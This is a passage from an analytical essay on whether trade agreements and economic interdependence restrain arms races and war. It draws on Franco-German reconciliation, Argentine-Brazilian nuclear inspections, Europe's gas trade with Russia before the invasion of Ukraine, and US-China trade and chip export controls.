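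The results also partly revive the sceptic's objection. Old enemies sign trade agreements when they have not fought for a while, and whatever stopped the fighting may already have ended the rivalry. France and West Germany are unusual because they signed only six years after the Second World War. The occupation also helps explain this, since the German government badly wanted equal status and the Americans were pressing both sides to cooperate. Governments in the middle of an arms race would usually have to wait for a lull before agreeing on a trade bloc.

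### The countries left outside

A trade bloc can also worsen relations with nonmembers, as Serbia's customs union with Bulgaria did with Austria-Hungary. *Regionalism and conflict* (2016) presents a model in which trade agreements make war less likely between members but more likely between a member and an outsider. *Insiders versus Outsiders* supports this with data on disputes from 1961 to 2000. When a trade agreement reduced an excluded country's exports, that country was more likely to clash with a member of the agreement.

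Only one of these studies is about arming. In a 2023 model, Sellak and Chang consider two adversaries and a third country that trades with both. Total arming is highest when the third country signs a free trade agreement with only one adversary. If the third country has such an agreement with both, they arm less than they would under worldwide free trade. Nobody has tested the model on real arms races, but it implies that a trade bloc meant to stop an arms race needs to include both rivals. Schuman offered Germany membership alongside France, but no Western bloc made the Soviet Union a similar offer.

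## Argentina and Brazil

In the late 1970s the military governments of Argentina and Brazil were learning to enrich uranium, partly in secret, and each had plans for a war against the other. By the end of 1991 they had renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to open their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors. Neither country was occupied by a foreign army or answered to a higher authority, which makes this a clearer case than France and West Germany. The case is evidence about weapons programmes more than about war, because the two countries had not fought each other since 1852.

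### Two enrichment programmes

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that powers reactors and bombs. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. The same equipment can produce both, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade, so other governments tend to suspect a country that enriches in secret. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to build bombs. Both also kept their enrichment work away from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants worldwide.

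Argentina announced in November 1983 that it had mastered uranium enrichment at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil announced its own success in September 1987. Neither country could yet enrich uranium on an industrial scale. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) reports that the director of Brazil's state nuclear company said in August 1987 that it could sell Argentina five tonnes of enriched uranium from 1989, but only at 0.85 per cent, barely above the natural level. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) finds that Brazil's secret programme aimed for low enrichment. The army, navy and air force had separate laboratories because they were competing for a small budget.

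Some of the evidence is more worrying. In August 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported shafts at Cachimbo in the Amazon, supposedly dug for nuclear tests. The government denied this until 1990. That September the science minister revealed that the armed forces had given President Collor a secret 50-page document with plans for a nuclear weapons programme.

### Whether it was an arms race

Scholars disagree about how much the two countries feared each other. Spektor describes one group of scholars, represented by João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, who think each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other's ambitions. A second group thinks the fear was never strong enough to motivate this.

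The newer documents favour the second school. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that the two countries' political rivalry "never developed into a nuclear rivalry". The CIA reported in October 1983 that it had no evidence of a weapons programme in Brazil. Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics* (2016) quotes the admiral who ran Brazil's navy from 1979 to 1984 as saying that it would be "stupid" to build a bomb because Brazil faced no threats.

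Not every officer agreed with him. In September 1985 a newspaper reported that an army general, Leônidas Gonçalves, supported building nuclear weapons, and the energy minister had to deny that this was government policy. Much of the reassuring evidence comes from interviews with retired officials, and Mallea and his co-editors warn that these men tended to describe the relationship as smoother than it was.

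The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil was not an arms race by the definition used here. Each country wanted to keep up with the other's technology, and in 1984 Brazil's foreign minister complained to his president that budget cuts would hurt the country's standing relative to Argentina. But Spektor found no sign that Brazil's leaders considered Argentina's progress dangerous enough to require a targeted response. The two countries gave up the option of a race before one had properly started, which is easier than ending one.

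### Restraint came before trade

Argentina and Brazil's worst quarrel of the 1970s was over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina spent years fighting the plan at the United Nations and elsewhere. In 1979 it accepted the dam, and in return Brazil let it sign the treaty governing that stretch of the river. In May 1980, President Figueiredo made the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian president in more than forty years, and the two governments, both led by generals, signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement.

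The table sets the main steps beside the trade between the two countries, rounded from Brazil's trade statistics.

| Year | Nuclear and political steps | Economic steps | Trade between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1979** | River agreement | | $1.6 billion |
| **1980** | Nuclear cooperation agreement (May) | | $1.8 billion |
| **1985** | Joint declaration on nuclear policy (November) | Commission to plan freer trade (November) | $1.0 billion |
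| **1986** | Agreement to help each other after nuclear accidents (July) | Integration accord (July) | $1.4 billion |
| **1987** | Brazil's president visits Pilcaniyeu (July) | | $1.4 billion |
| **1988** | Argentina's president visits Brazil's enrichment site (April); Brazil's visits an Argentine reprocessing plant (November) | Integration treaty (November) | $1.7 billion |
| **1990** | Both renounce nuclear weapons (November) | | $2.0 billion |
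| **1991** | Joint inspection agency (July) | Mercosur treaty (March) | $3.1 billion |

Trade between Argentina and Brazil fell by almost half between 1980 and 1985, during a severe debt crisis, while the two governments kept talking about nuclear matters. In 1985 it equalled only around 1 per cent of Argentina's GDP and 0.5 per cent of Brazil's. When the presidents toured each other's secret plants, the two countries still traded less than in 1980. Trade grew about sevenfold between 1990 and 1998, after both had accepted inspections. Mallea and Spektor call the early trade "modest" and say that the attempt at reconciliation came before both democracy and economic interdependence. Dunlap, in a history of the two nuclear programmes, also places the nonproliferation measures before broad economic integration.

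Expected trade may have mattered more. Presidents Alfonsín of Argentina and Sarney of Brazil issued the nuclear declaration and set up the trade commission at the same meeting, at Iguaçu in November 1985. But the two countries had signed their first nuclear agreement five years earlier.

### Mercosur as a security bargain

Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded Mercosur, a trade bloc, in March 1991. It grew out of the accords of 1986 and 1988, which had both political and commercial aims. In Argentina, President Alfonsín had a restless army. In Brazil, Sarney had become president only because the elected president died, and officers were watching him closely. A friendly neighbour gave both presidents a good reason to keep soldiers out of politics and away from the budget. By 1984 Argentine military academies had already stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy.

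Mercosur's founding treaty did not limit weapons or make market access depend on nuclear inspections. The members added a political condition in 1998, a protocol that lets them suspend a country where democracy breaks down. They used it against Paraguay in 2012, after its congress removed the president in a hurried trial. Paraguay lost its seat at meetings but kept its trade privileges, the most valuable benefit of membership.

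### How the inspections work

The idea of mutual inspections outside the NPT came from Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, who travelled to both capitals in August 1977 to propose it. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the plan at once, but the Argentines liked it and kept returning to it. At Iguaçu in 1985 they wanted the declaration to mention bilateral safeguards, but Brazil would accept only a working group.

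Meanwhile, the governments made a habit of warning each other before nuclear announcements. Argentina told Brazil about Pilcaniyeu before telling the public, and Figueiredo wrote back with congratulations. Sarney sent an envoy to Alfonsín before making his own announcement in 1987. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes the inspection system as the result of this slow building of confidence.

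The two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) on 18 July 1991. According to ABACC, the agreement took effect that December. Each country's nuclear authority keeps accounts of the country's uranium and plutonium and reports them to the agency in Rio de Janeiro. The agency sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. If a plant held 500 kg of uranium at the last visit and has since received 200 kg and shipped 150 kg, the inspectors should find 550 kg. If they find 530 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 20 kg. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to detect anyone moving material between visits.

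Inspectors from a rival country have a strong motive to catch cheating. Other countries might still worry that two governments that both dislike outside inspectors would cover for each other. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, notes that a further agreement among Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA gives the IAEA its own safeguards duties. IAEA inspectors work alongside ABACC's but reach their own conclusions.

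ABACC cannot punish anyone. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States, much as in ordinary arms control. Inspectors have also had to accept some secrecy. When Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant at Resende in the 2000s, it refused to let them see the centrifuges, saying it feared industrial espionage.

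### Solingen's argument about open economies

Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, offers the best-known economic explanation. She divides the groups that compete to run a country into two coalitions. One consists of large banks, exporters, skilled workers and others who gain from open markets. The other includes firms that depend on trade protection, state employees and often the armed forces.

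The first coalition had two reasons to give up nuclear ambitions. From the 1970s the United States and other suppliers restricted technology for countries that refused full inspections, and a bad reputation could make it harder for a government to get the loans and foreign investment it needed. At home, a nuclear programme supported the state companies and military budgets that these groups wanted to cut. They saw little use for a bomb in the first place, so they were not simply giving up the right to one in exchange for economic benefits.

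Her argument fits the end of the rivalry well. Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil both began drastic market reforms around 1990. In November 1990 they renounced nuclear weapons and agreed on mutual inspections, which Sarney had never accepted. Menem's planners wanted to privatise much of the Argentine nuclear programme.

She also writes that the two rivals' need for the rest of the world restrains them, and that cooperation of this kind does not depend on how much they trade with each other. This restraint differs from the opportunity cost of war, and it seems to conflict with Martin and colleagues' finding that trade with third countries makes neighbours more likely to fight. Here, though, the third countries attached conditions, and an Argentine government could not replace American approval with better relations with Brazil.

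The early period fits Solingen's argument less well. Martínez de Hoz, the economy minister under the Argentine junta, favoured open markets, but the navy protected the nuclear programme from him and he eventually lost his job. Brazil stopped paying its foreign debt in 1987, the year Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu, and neither he nor Alfonsín was strongly committed to free markets. Solingen acknowledges that both governments moved slowly on economic reform and on nuclear cooperation, and she counts this as support. But it does not explain why they showed each other secret plants that no outside inspector had entered.

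Her theory is also about countries that are already tempted to acquire nuclear weapons. Mexico had a heavily protected economy in the 1960s, yet it led the negotiations for the treaty that bans them from Latin America.

### Civilian rule, outside pressure and cost

Two dictatorships signed the 1980 agreement, so civilian rule cannot explain it, but civilian rule does help explain what followed. Alfonsín took office in December 1983 promising civilian control of the nuclear programme, and Brazil's 1988 constitution limited nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. Both presidents used the visits to assert their authority over their own officers. But Solingen points out that elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to reach a similar agreement, so democracy on both sides is not enough.

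Resentment of the United States best explains why Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate on nuclear matters. President Carter's administration persuaded West Germany to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from Brazil, and was in a dispute with Argentina over a reactor and a heavy-water plant. Both governments saw the NPT as a way for the nuclear powers to hold other countries back. According to Americas Quarterly (2015), they found American policy more threatening than each other's programmes. They hoped that a common front would protect their nuclear industries and that some openness between them would reduce foreign suspicion.

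The suppliers' restrictions also did some harm by helping to create the secret plants that Argentina and Brazil later had to inspect. When foreign suppliers refused them technology, both countries put more effort into enriching uranium themselves and hid part of the work.

Cost explains why both nuclear programmes shrank. In the 1980s both governments had foreign debt and high inflation, and their finance ministries thought nuclear spending scared off investors. As in the Soviet case, though, cost explains the cuts better than it explains the inspections.

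The evidence suggests that the river settlement and the quarrel with Washington started the talks, that the civilian presidents expanded them into visits, and that the need for foreign money helped Menem and Collor complete the process. Trade between the two countries contributed little before 1985, but afterwards it probably gave both another reason to keep cooperating.

### Other pairs of rivals

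Argentina and Brazil had settled their main dispute before they signed any nuclear agreement. India and Pakistan are still divided over Kashmir. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they exchange lists of those sites every January, but neither lets the other's inspectors in. Rivals with an unresolved territorial dispute would have to settle it first, or find a way to trust inspectors they suspect of choosing targets for an attack.

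It also helped that neither country had a bomb. ABACC's inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civilian use, and neither country had to hand over warheads or prove that it had hidden none. A country that cheated would probably have needed years to build an arsenal, so the right to withdraw from the agreement was a reasonable safeguard for the other. That right would be a poor safeguard against a rival that needed only a few months to gain a decisive lead.

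Argentina and Brazil were less evenly matched than they look. Argentina announced enrichment four years before Brazil, but Brazil's economy was much larger and Argentina had just lost a war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. Kupchan's school thinks Argentina sought agreements because it was falling behind. If so, a weaker state may be eager to constrain a stronger one through agreements, provided it does not expect an attack. Spektor adds that Argentina had so little fear of a Brazilian bomb that it could wait for Brazil to catch up politically, a policy its officials called "strategic patience". It kept waiting even after reports of the shafts at Cachimbo, which a more frightened government would probably not have done.

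### Brazil's nuclear submarine

Brazil has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since 1979. It would carry ordinary torpedoes, but its reactor would use enriched uranium, which inspectors cannot easily check at sea. Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026) reports that Brazil and the IAEA have still not agreed on how to inspect the programme, because Brazil fears that inspectors would expose sensitive details. The project and four conventional submarines have cost about 40 billion reais since 2008, and engineers are still assembling the prototype reactor on land. Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that delivery is running 13 years late and that the navy needs another $194 million a year.

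Argentina has worried about Brazil's intentions before. In 2004 Brazil's science minister said that the country should learn how to build nuclear weapons, and lost his job for it. According to a 2009 American embassy cable that Spektor cites, Argentine officials thought that if Brazil left ABACC or developed a weapons capability, they would show off their own technology without building a bomb, perhaps with a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

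Relations between the two presidents are now much worse than they were then. Perfil's *Brasil construye poder en el Atlántico Sur* (2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, appeared at a São Paulo event for Flávio Bolsonaro, a political opponent of Brazil's President Lula, and that a chargé d'affaires replaced an ambassador in the row that followed. Until the row, Lula's government had been negotiating to sell military technology to Argentina.

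## Russia, Ukraine and Europe's gas

West Germany bought Soviet gas in the hope that better relations would follow, whereas Argentina and Brazil settled their quarrel before they traded much. Germany continued this policy with Russia after reunification. Russia was still Europe's largest gas supplier when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and many people concluded that trade had failed to keep the peace. Others replied that Russia's trade with Ukraine had collapsed before the invasion. Most of the evidence from this case is about war, although an arms race between Russia and the rest of Europe has followed.

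### Gas for pipes

The Soviet Union had enormous gas fields but could not make enough good wide steel pipe to bring the gas west. Under a deal signed in Essen on 1 February 1970, West German steelmakers supplied pipe worth 1.2 billion marks for a 2,000 km line, and the Soviet Union agreed to deliver 3 billion cubic metres of gas a year for twenty years. Perovic (2022) writes in *Wandel durch Handel* that Chancellor Willy Brandt's government promoted such deals in the firm belief that trade would bring the two sides closer and lead to change. The title, which means "change through trade", plays on "change through rapprochement", a 1963 slogan of Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr.

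Bösch (2014) found in *Energy diplomacy* that the companies were already negotiating in the summer of 1969, before Brandt became chancellor and the policy began. Bavaria's conservative economics ministry helped, because the state was far from any port and paid high prices for energy.

According to Bösch, Brandt's successor, Helmut Schmidt, defended the trade to President Carter in March 1980, ten weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, by saying that countries do not shoot at their trading partners. He also argued that if the Soviet Union could tap its own oil and gas, it would be less interested in other countries' reserves. In November 1981 the companies signed a much larger contract, meant to raise the Soviet share of West Germany's gas to about 30 per cent. The United States objected that this would let Moscow put pressure on Bonn.

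Schmidt did not rely on gas to stop the arms race. In 1977 he called for a Western answer to the SS-20 missiles, and he backed NATO's December 1979 decision to put new American missiles in Europe if talks failed. Both sides kept deploying missiles while the gas flowed.

The pipelines kept operating after the Soviet Union collapsed. Nord Stream, which ran under the Baltic from Russia to Germany, opened in 2011. A group of companies agreed in 2015 to build a second line, Nord Stream 2, a year after Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine. Clean Energy Wire's *Brandt's pipelines, Putin's gas* summarises the historian Gregor Schöllgen's argument that the Baltic route was an old project that President Putin merely took over. Schöllgen thinks Poland, Ukraine and others had good reason to fear losing their gas transit income. Russian gas crossing Ukraine fell from about 140 billion cubic metres in 1998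 to about 42 billion in 2021. The new pipelines therefore tied Russia to Germany while making Russia less dependent on Ukraine.

American sanctions halted construction of the Nord Stream 2 pipeline in December 2019, about 20 days before the last weld was due, according to Ost-Ausschuss' *Jahrbuch 2020* (2020), the yearbook of a German business association. Russia finished it in 2021, but Germany never let it open. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, Germany's president and a former foreign minister, admitted in April 2022 that holding on to the project had been a mistake.

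### Who depended on whom

By most measures, Russia depended more on the European Union in 2021 than the EU did on Russia:

| | European Union | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade with the other, as a share of all goods trade** | 6% | 36% |
| **Trade with the other, relative to GDP** | just under 2% | about 17% |
| **Gas** | 45% of its imports came from Russia | nearly two thirds of its exports went to the EU |

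Albert Hirschman's 1945 book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, explains why such differences matter. In the 1930s Nazi Germany bought so much from the small states of south-eastern Europe that they could not risk offending it. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Hirschman argued that a state gains power from its ability to break off trade, and that this power depends on how much harder adjusting would be for its partner than for itself. By that reasoning, Europe should have had leverage over Russia.

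Over a single winter, though, gas gave Russia the advantage. A buyer connected to a pipeline can't quickly find another supplier, and Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. Russia could go without gas sales for much longer, because it earned about three times as much from oil as from gas. Losing three months of gas sales to the EU would have cost it perhaps $12 billion at 2021 prices, and it held about $630 billion in foreign reserves.

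Russia used this advantage in 2022, cutting deliveries in stages until Nord Stream stopped at the end of August. Gas prices in Europe rose to more than ten times their usual level, but European governments kept supporting Ukraine. European countries bought liquefied gas from elsewhere, used less gas, and reduced Russia's share of EU gas imports to about 19 per cent by 2024.

This outcome fits what Hirschman wrote in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), where he criticised his own book for overlooking that the dependent country usually works harder to escape than the dominant one works to keep it dependent. Russia lost its best gas market and gained no lasting influence, although households and factories across Europe paid heavily to end their dependence.

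The West also had financial leverage over Russia, which Hirschman had not studied. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, notes that international financial markets were inactive when Hirschman wrote. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a month into the war that nobody had expected the freeze. If so, the prospect of it could not have deterred the invasion.

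### The two trading relationships

Russia's share of Ukrainian exports fell from 25.7 per cent in 2012 to 9.9 per cent in 2016, and its share of Ukrainian imports fell from 32.4 to 13.1 per cent, according to a study by Vasily Korovkin and Alexey Makarin that Thoenig cites. Trade fell most among firms in districts with few ethnic Russians, which Korovkin and Makarin link to lost trust and rising nationalism. By contrast, Russia's goods trade with the EU was still worth about €257 billion in 2021, down from more than €300 billion in 2012.

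People who say that the invasion refutes the commercial peace are thinking of Russia's trade with the EU, while those who say that it supports the theory are thinking of Russia's trade with Ukraine. The opportunity cost of war helps to connect the two views, because it includes only what the war itself would interrupt. An attack on Ukraine was certain to wreck Russia's trade with Ukraine, but Russia would lose its European trade only if European governments chose to stop buying and selling. After Russia seized Crimea, they had imposed limited sanctions and allowed a new gas pipeline, so Putin had some reason to expect a mild response.

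Trade was also part of the original quarrel. In 2013 Russia wanted Ukraine in its customs union, while the EU offered Ukraine an agreement incompatible with joining that union. Russia held up Ukrainian goods at the border that summer, and in November President Yanukovych refused to sign the EU agreement. Protesters drove him from office in February 2014, and Russia seized Crimea within weeks. Trade blocs can create similar tension with countries outside them, but here two blocs were competing for the same country.

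### A model of the risk of war

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, estimate how Ukraine's turn away from Russian trade affected the risk of war. They adapt a model they had built for the United States and China. As in Martin and colleagues' 2008 model, two leaders with private information negotiate over a dispute. One side can pay the other to keep the peace, so each understates its cost of war to get a better deal. War breaks out if the costs they announce are too low to allow an agreement. Their equations imply that this happens when the true combined cost is less than a quarter of its highest possible value.

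To estimate the costs, they simulate each economy at peace and at war, using trade data for 1995 to 2021. The simulated war resembles the real one:

| Effect of the war | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of workers** | 1.95% | 1.38% |
| **Economic damage, relative to GDP** | 31% | 0.16% |
| **Fall in trade with each other** | 85% | 85% |
| **Fall in trade with other countries** | 15% | 15% |

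The opportunity cost of war is the difference between a country's consumption in the two simulations. The chance of peace is then

(C_U + C_R)² / η²

where C_U and C_R are the costs to Ukraine and Russia, and η measures how uncertain the leaders are about each other. If the formula gives more than 1, peace is certain. Mayer and his co-authors chose η so that the chance of peace was exactly 100 per cent in 1995. Ukraine had agreed the year before to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders.

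After 2014 Ukraine cut Russia's share of the parts and materials it used to about a quarter of its former level, and bought more from the EU. This reduced Ukraine's potential losses from a war by nearly 2 per cent of consumption. But in the model it also raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points, because a country with less to lose will concede less to avoid fighting. By 2021 the modelled chance of peace was 94 per cent.

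*How sanctions imposed by third countries could prevent war*, the Swiss National Science Foundation's summary of the study it helped to fund, attributes the greater danger of war to a fall in Russia's potential losses. Russia's cost of war did decline gradually from the early 2000s, but in the study itself the sharp change after 2014 is in Ukraine's. In the model, peace depends largely on how much Ukraine will pay for it. The expected payment is about a tenth of Ukraine's consumption, which many Ukrainians would call submission.

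The formula squares the costs, so small changes in them matter a great deal. A 94 per cent chance of peace means that the combined cost of war had fallen only 3 per cent, or less than $1 billion in the model's 1995 dollars, below the level that guarantees peace. Nobody can measure the cost of a future war to within 3 per cent.

The model is also poor at identifying dangerous rivals. Using a simpler version with data for 2018, Thoenig estimated that Russia and Ukraine had a 94 per cent chance of settling a dispute peacefully, compared with 54 per cent for Greece and Turkey and 44 per cent for Israel and Egypt, which have been at peace since 1979. He warns that these estimates are not definitive, and they apply only once a serious dispute has begun. Even so, Russia and Ukraine, which fought Europe's largest war since 1945, looked much safer than the average pair of nearby countries.

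Cause and effect are hard to separate here too. Ukraine stopped buying from Russia because Russia had taken Crimea and backed an armed revolt in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Those attacks could explain both the fall in trade and the later invasion.

### Would a threat of sanctions have worked?

Mayer and colleagues then add sanctions to the simulation, as if Western governments had announced them in 2021. If Russia had known that an invasion would bring the sanctions of 2022, the chance of peace would have risen from 94 to 97.5 per cent. With the broader sanctions in force by 2024, it would have been nearly 100 per cent. They conclude that the 2024 package could have deterred the invasion.

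Sanctions that applied whether or not Russia attacked would have slightly lowered the chance of peace, because they would have cut Russia's trade in advance and left it less to lose by fighting. Mayer and colleagues count the 2014 sanctions as this kind, because Russia could not escape them by leaving Ukraine alone in future. A club's benefit has to be conditional for the same reason.

The deterrence claim is weaker than it sounds. In the model, the threat removes a 6 per cent risk of war. If Putin was already determined to invade, the real risk was far higher, and the same threat might have made little difference. Mayer and colleagues may also overstate how much the sanctions would have reduced trade, and so what they would have cost Russia. They report a coefficient of −0.636 from an equation in logarithms, which normally means a fall of about 47 per cent. Their model uses a fall of about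 64 per cent, which would be right only if they had already converted the coefficient.

The simulated packages restrict Western exports to Russia, and only the harshest adds a ban on Russian oil. None includes gas, the trade on which Germany had placed its political hopes, so the study does not show whether a threat to stop buying it would have restrained Russia.

The United States and Europe threatened heavy sanctions to deter the invasion, according to ECFR's *Tough trade*, which was written beforehand and warns that Russia might cut off gas in reply. Laurent's *Energy Will Test Europe’s Unity on Ukraine*, a newspaper column from the week of the invasion, says that officials quietly hoped they would never have to carry out the threat. Mayer and colleagues assume that Russia would have believed the threat. To make it believable, the 27 EU governments would have had to agree in advance on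 measures that took them more than two years to adopt during the war.

The model also holds only if the leader weighs economic losses. In July 2021 Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and a leader who believes this may accept a large fall in national consumption to prove it. WiredGov's *Why Economic Pain Won’t Stop Russia’s War* argues that governments rarely abandon wars because they have become expensive. This is weaker evidence about starting wars, since a government already fighting has more to lose by giving up. But Ito's finding that trade does little to restrain autocracies is another reason to doubt the model.

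Even a leader who did count the losses would have relied on forecasts made in 2021, whereas Mayer and colleagues use the casualties and destruction of the long war that followed. Western intelligence agencies expected Kyiv to fall within days, and Putin probably expected something similar. The threat of sanctions looks smaller to a leader who expects to win before they take effect.

Finally, the model leaves out the commitment problem. Ukraine's army was improving with Western help, and Russian leaders may have expected a harder fight later. If so, better information about each side's costs would not have kept the peace.

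### Trading during the war

In *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, Grinberg (2026) questions an assumption behind the whole argument, that war ends trade. She finds that opponents in most great-power wars since 1854 continued some trade with each other. In the First World War, Britain licensed imports of German hosiery needles because its textile industry needed them. India exported steel and coal to Pakistan during their 1965 war.

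She argues that governments consider how soon a product could help the enemy fight. They stop selling weapons at once but may go on selling raw cotton if they expect the war to end before the enemy can use it. They also continue trade that an important industry can't replace, unless the war threatens the state's survival.

Russian gas crossed Ukraine until January 2025, almost three years into the full-scale invasion. Ukraine earned transit fees, Russia earned several times as much from the sales, and customers in central Europe kept receiving gas. Ukraine did not ban direct imports from Russia until April 2022, or direct exports until that September, and goods continued to move between the two through other countries.

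The gas trade does not fully fit Grinberg's explanation, because Ukraine was fighting for its survival and by her reasoning should have stopped even valuable trade with Russia. It probably waited because it depended on European support, and some of the governments whose votes it needed still wanted the gas. Oil has given those governments similar influence. Brussels Signal's *EU tries to extend Russian sanctions to Chinese companies, China punches back* (2026) reports that Hungary and Slovakia lifted their vetoes on the EU's twentieth sanctions package only after Ukraine restarted the transit of Russian oil on 22 April 2026.

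Wartime trade weakens the opportunity-cost argument because a government loses only the trade that stops. In the first section's bargaining example, trade worth 15 to each state widened the range of peaceful deals from 40–60 to 25–75. If two thirds of that trade would survive a war, the range widens only to 35–65. Governments also try hardest to save the trade they would miss most, so the trade that survives may make up a larger share of the value than of the volume.

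The average is less favourable to Grinberg, because most trade between enemies usually stops. Mayer and colleagues take their figure of an 85 per cent fall from Glick and Taylor's study. But Russia's trade with the rest of the world held up well at first. The invasion pushed up energy prices, and Russia's current-account surplus reached a record in 2022. The sanctions worked more slowly. Perrotta Berlin (2026), in *Sanctions Against Russia*, concludes that they failed to deter aggression but have limited Russia's revenues and its access to advanced technology.

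### Rearmament since 2022

Russia and the rest of Europe were not in an arms race for most of the years when the gas trade was growing. Russia began a large rearmament programme in 2011, while many European governments were still cutting their forces. Oil and gas supplied more than a third of Russia's federal revenue in 2021, so its European customers helped pay for the weapons.

Europe and Russia are now arming against each other. EU members spent about €218 billion on defence in 2021, €343 billion in 2024 and an estimated €381 billion in 2025. Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, whose members agreed in June 2025 to aim to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence by 2035, plus another 1.5 per cent on related needs such as roads and cyber defence. SIPRI estimated Russia's military spending at 7.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, up from about 4 per cent in 2021. Much of that pays for the war in Ukraine,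 but European governments also have to plan for what Russia could do with its army once the fighting stops.

The ties between Russia and Europe did not prevent this race, and both sides have cut most of them since it began. It is tempting to blame the gas trade for Germany's small military budget before 2022, since a government that trusts its supplier has less reason to buy tanks. A comparison with two other NATO members, using the alliance's figures for military spending, suggests otherwise:

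| | Share of gas from Russia, 2021 | Military spending, 2021 | Military spending, 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | over half | 1.5% of GDP | 2.4% of GDP |
| **Poland** | about half | 2.2% of GDP | 4.5% of GDP |
| **Spain** | about a tenth | 1.0% of GDP | 2.0% of GDP |

Spain bought little Russian gas and spent even less on its military than Germany. Poland relied on Russian gas almost as heavily as Germany but spent much more on its military, because it borders both Ukraine and Russian territory and had never believed that buying the gas made it safe.

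## The United States, China and the trade in chips

The United States and China have built much closer economic ties than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did, but China has kept arming throughout. By American customs figures, the two countries traded goods worth about $121 billion in 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization, and a record $690 billion in 2022. The 2022 total was about 2.7 per cent of American GDP, more than sixty times the share for trade with the Soviet Union in 1987. By SIPRI's estimates, China's military spending has risen for more than thirty years in a row, to roughly $330 billion in 2025.

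China's nuclear arsenal grew slowly at first and then much faster:

| Year | Goods trade between the two countries | China's warheads the following January |
|---|---|---|
| **2012** | $536 billion | about 250 |
| **2022** | $690 billion | about 410 |
| **2025** | $415 billion | about 620 |

China was already expanding its nuclear arsenal before its trade with the United States fell, which suggests that the fall in trade did not cause the expansion. Satellite pictures showed well over 200 new missile silos under construction in 2021, when trade was close to its peak. Between 2022 and 2025 trade fell by 40 per cent and the arsenal grew by half. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

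Around Taiwan, the two countries are in an arms race. China has built ships, submarines and missiles to keep American forces away from the island, and the United States has bought long-range anti-ship missiles and found more bases in the Philippines. China's nuclear build-up is less clearly part of a race, because the American stockpile has not grown in response. Both build-ups continue, and the economic ties were in place well before the nuclear one sped up. Trade also helped China pay for its weapons, though it was not the motive for building them. China probably built them because it feared American missile defences and because it could do little in the crisis of 1996, when the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan.

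### Control of a bottleneck

The value of trade doesn't show how much harm either country could do by stopping it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Payments, data and parts tend to pass through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). In 2012, for example, European law forced SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries most messages between the world's banks, to disconnect Iranian banks.

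Unlike the power that Hirschman described, power over a hub can rest on very little trade. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024, but the magnets made from these metals go into car motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. In May 2025 Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it had run out of magnets. China refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. It also produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

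The United States controls a bottleneck in the supply of AI chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the best ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, but it needs American software and equipment to do so. The United States claims the right to control foreign products made with such technology.

A bottleneck loses its value once other countries find a way round it. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so other countries could produce it within a few years if they were willing to pay more. Advanced chips are much harder to copy, but China has spent heavily trying, and each new American restriction gives it another reason to continue.

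### Chip controls, mineral controls and truces

Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* traces the American rules back to October 2022, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) covers the Chinese ones from December 2024. The main moves were these:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | |
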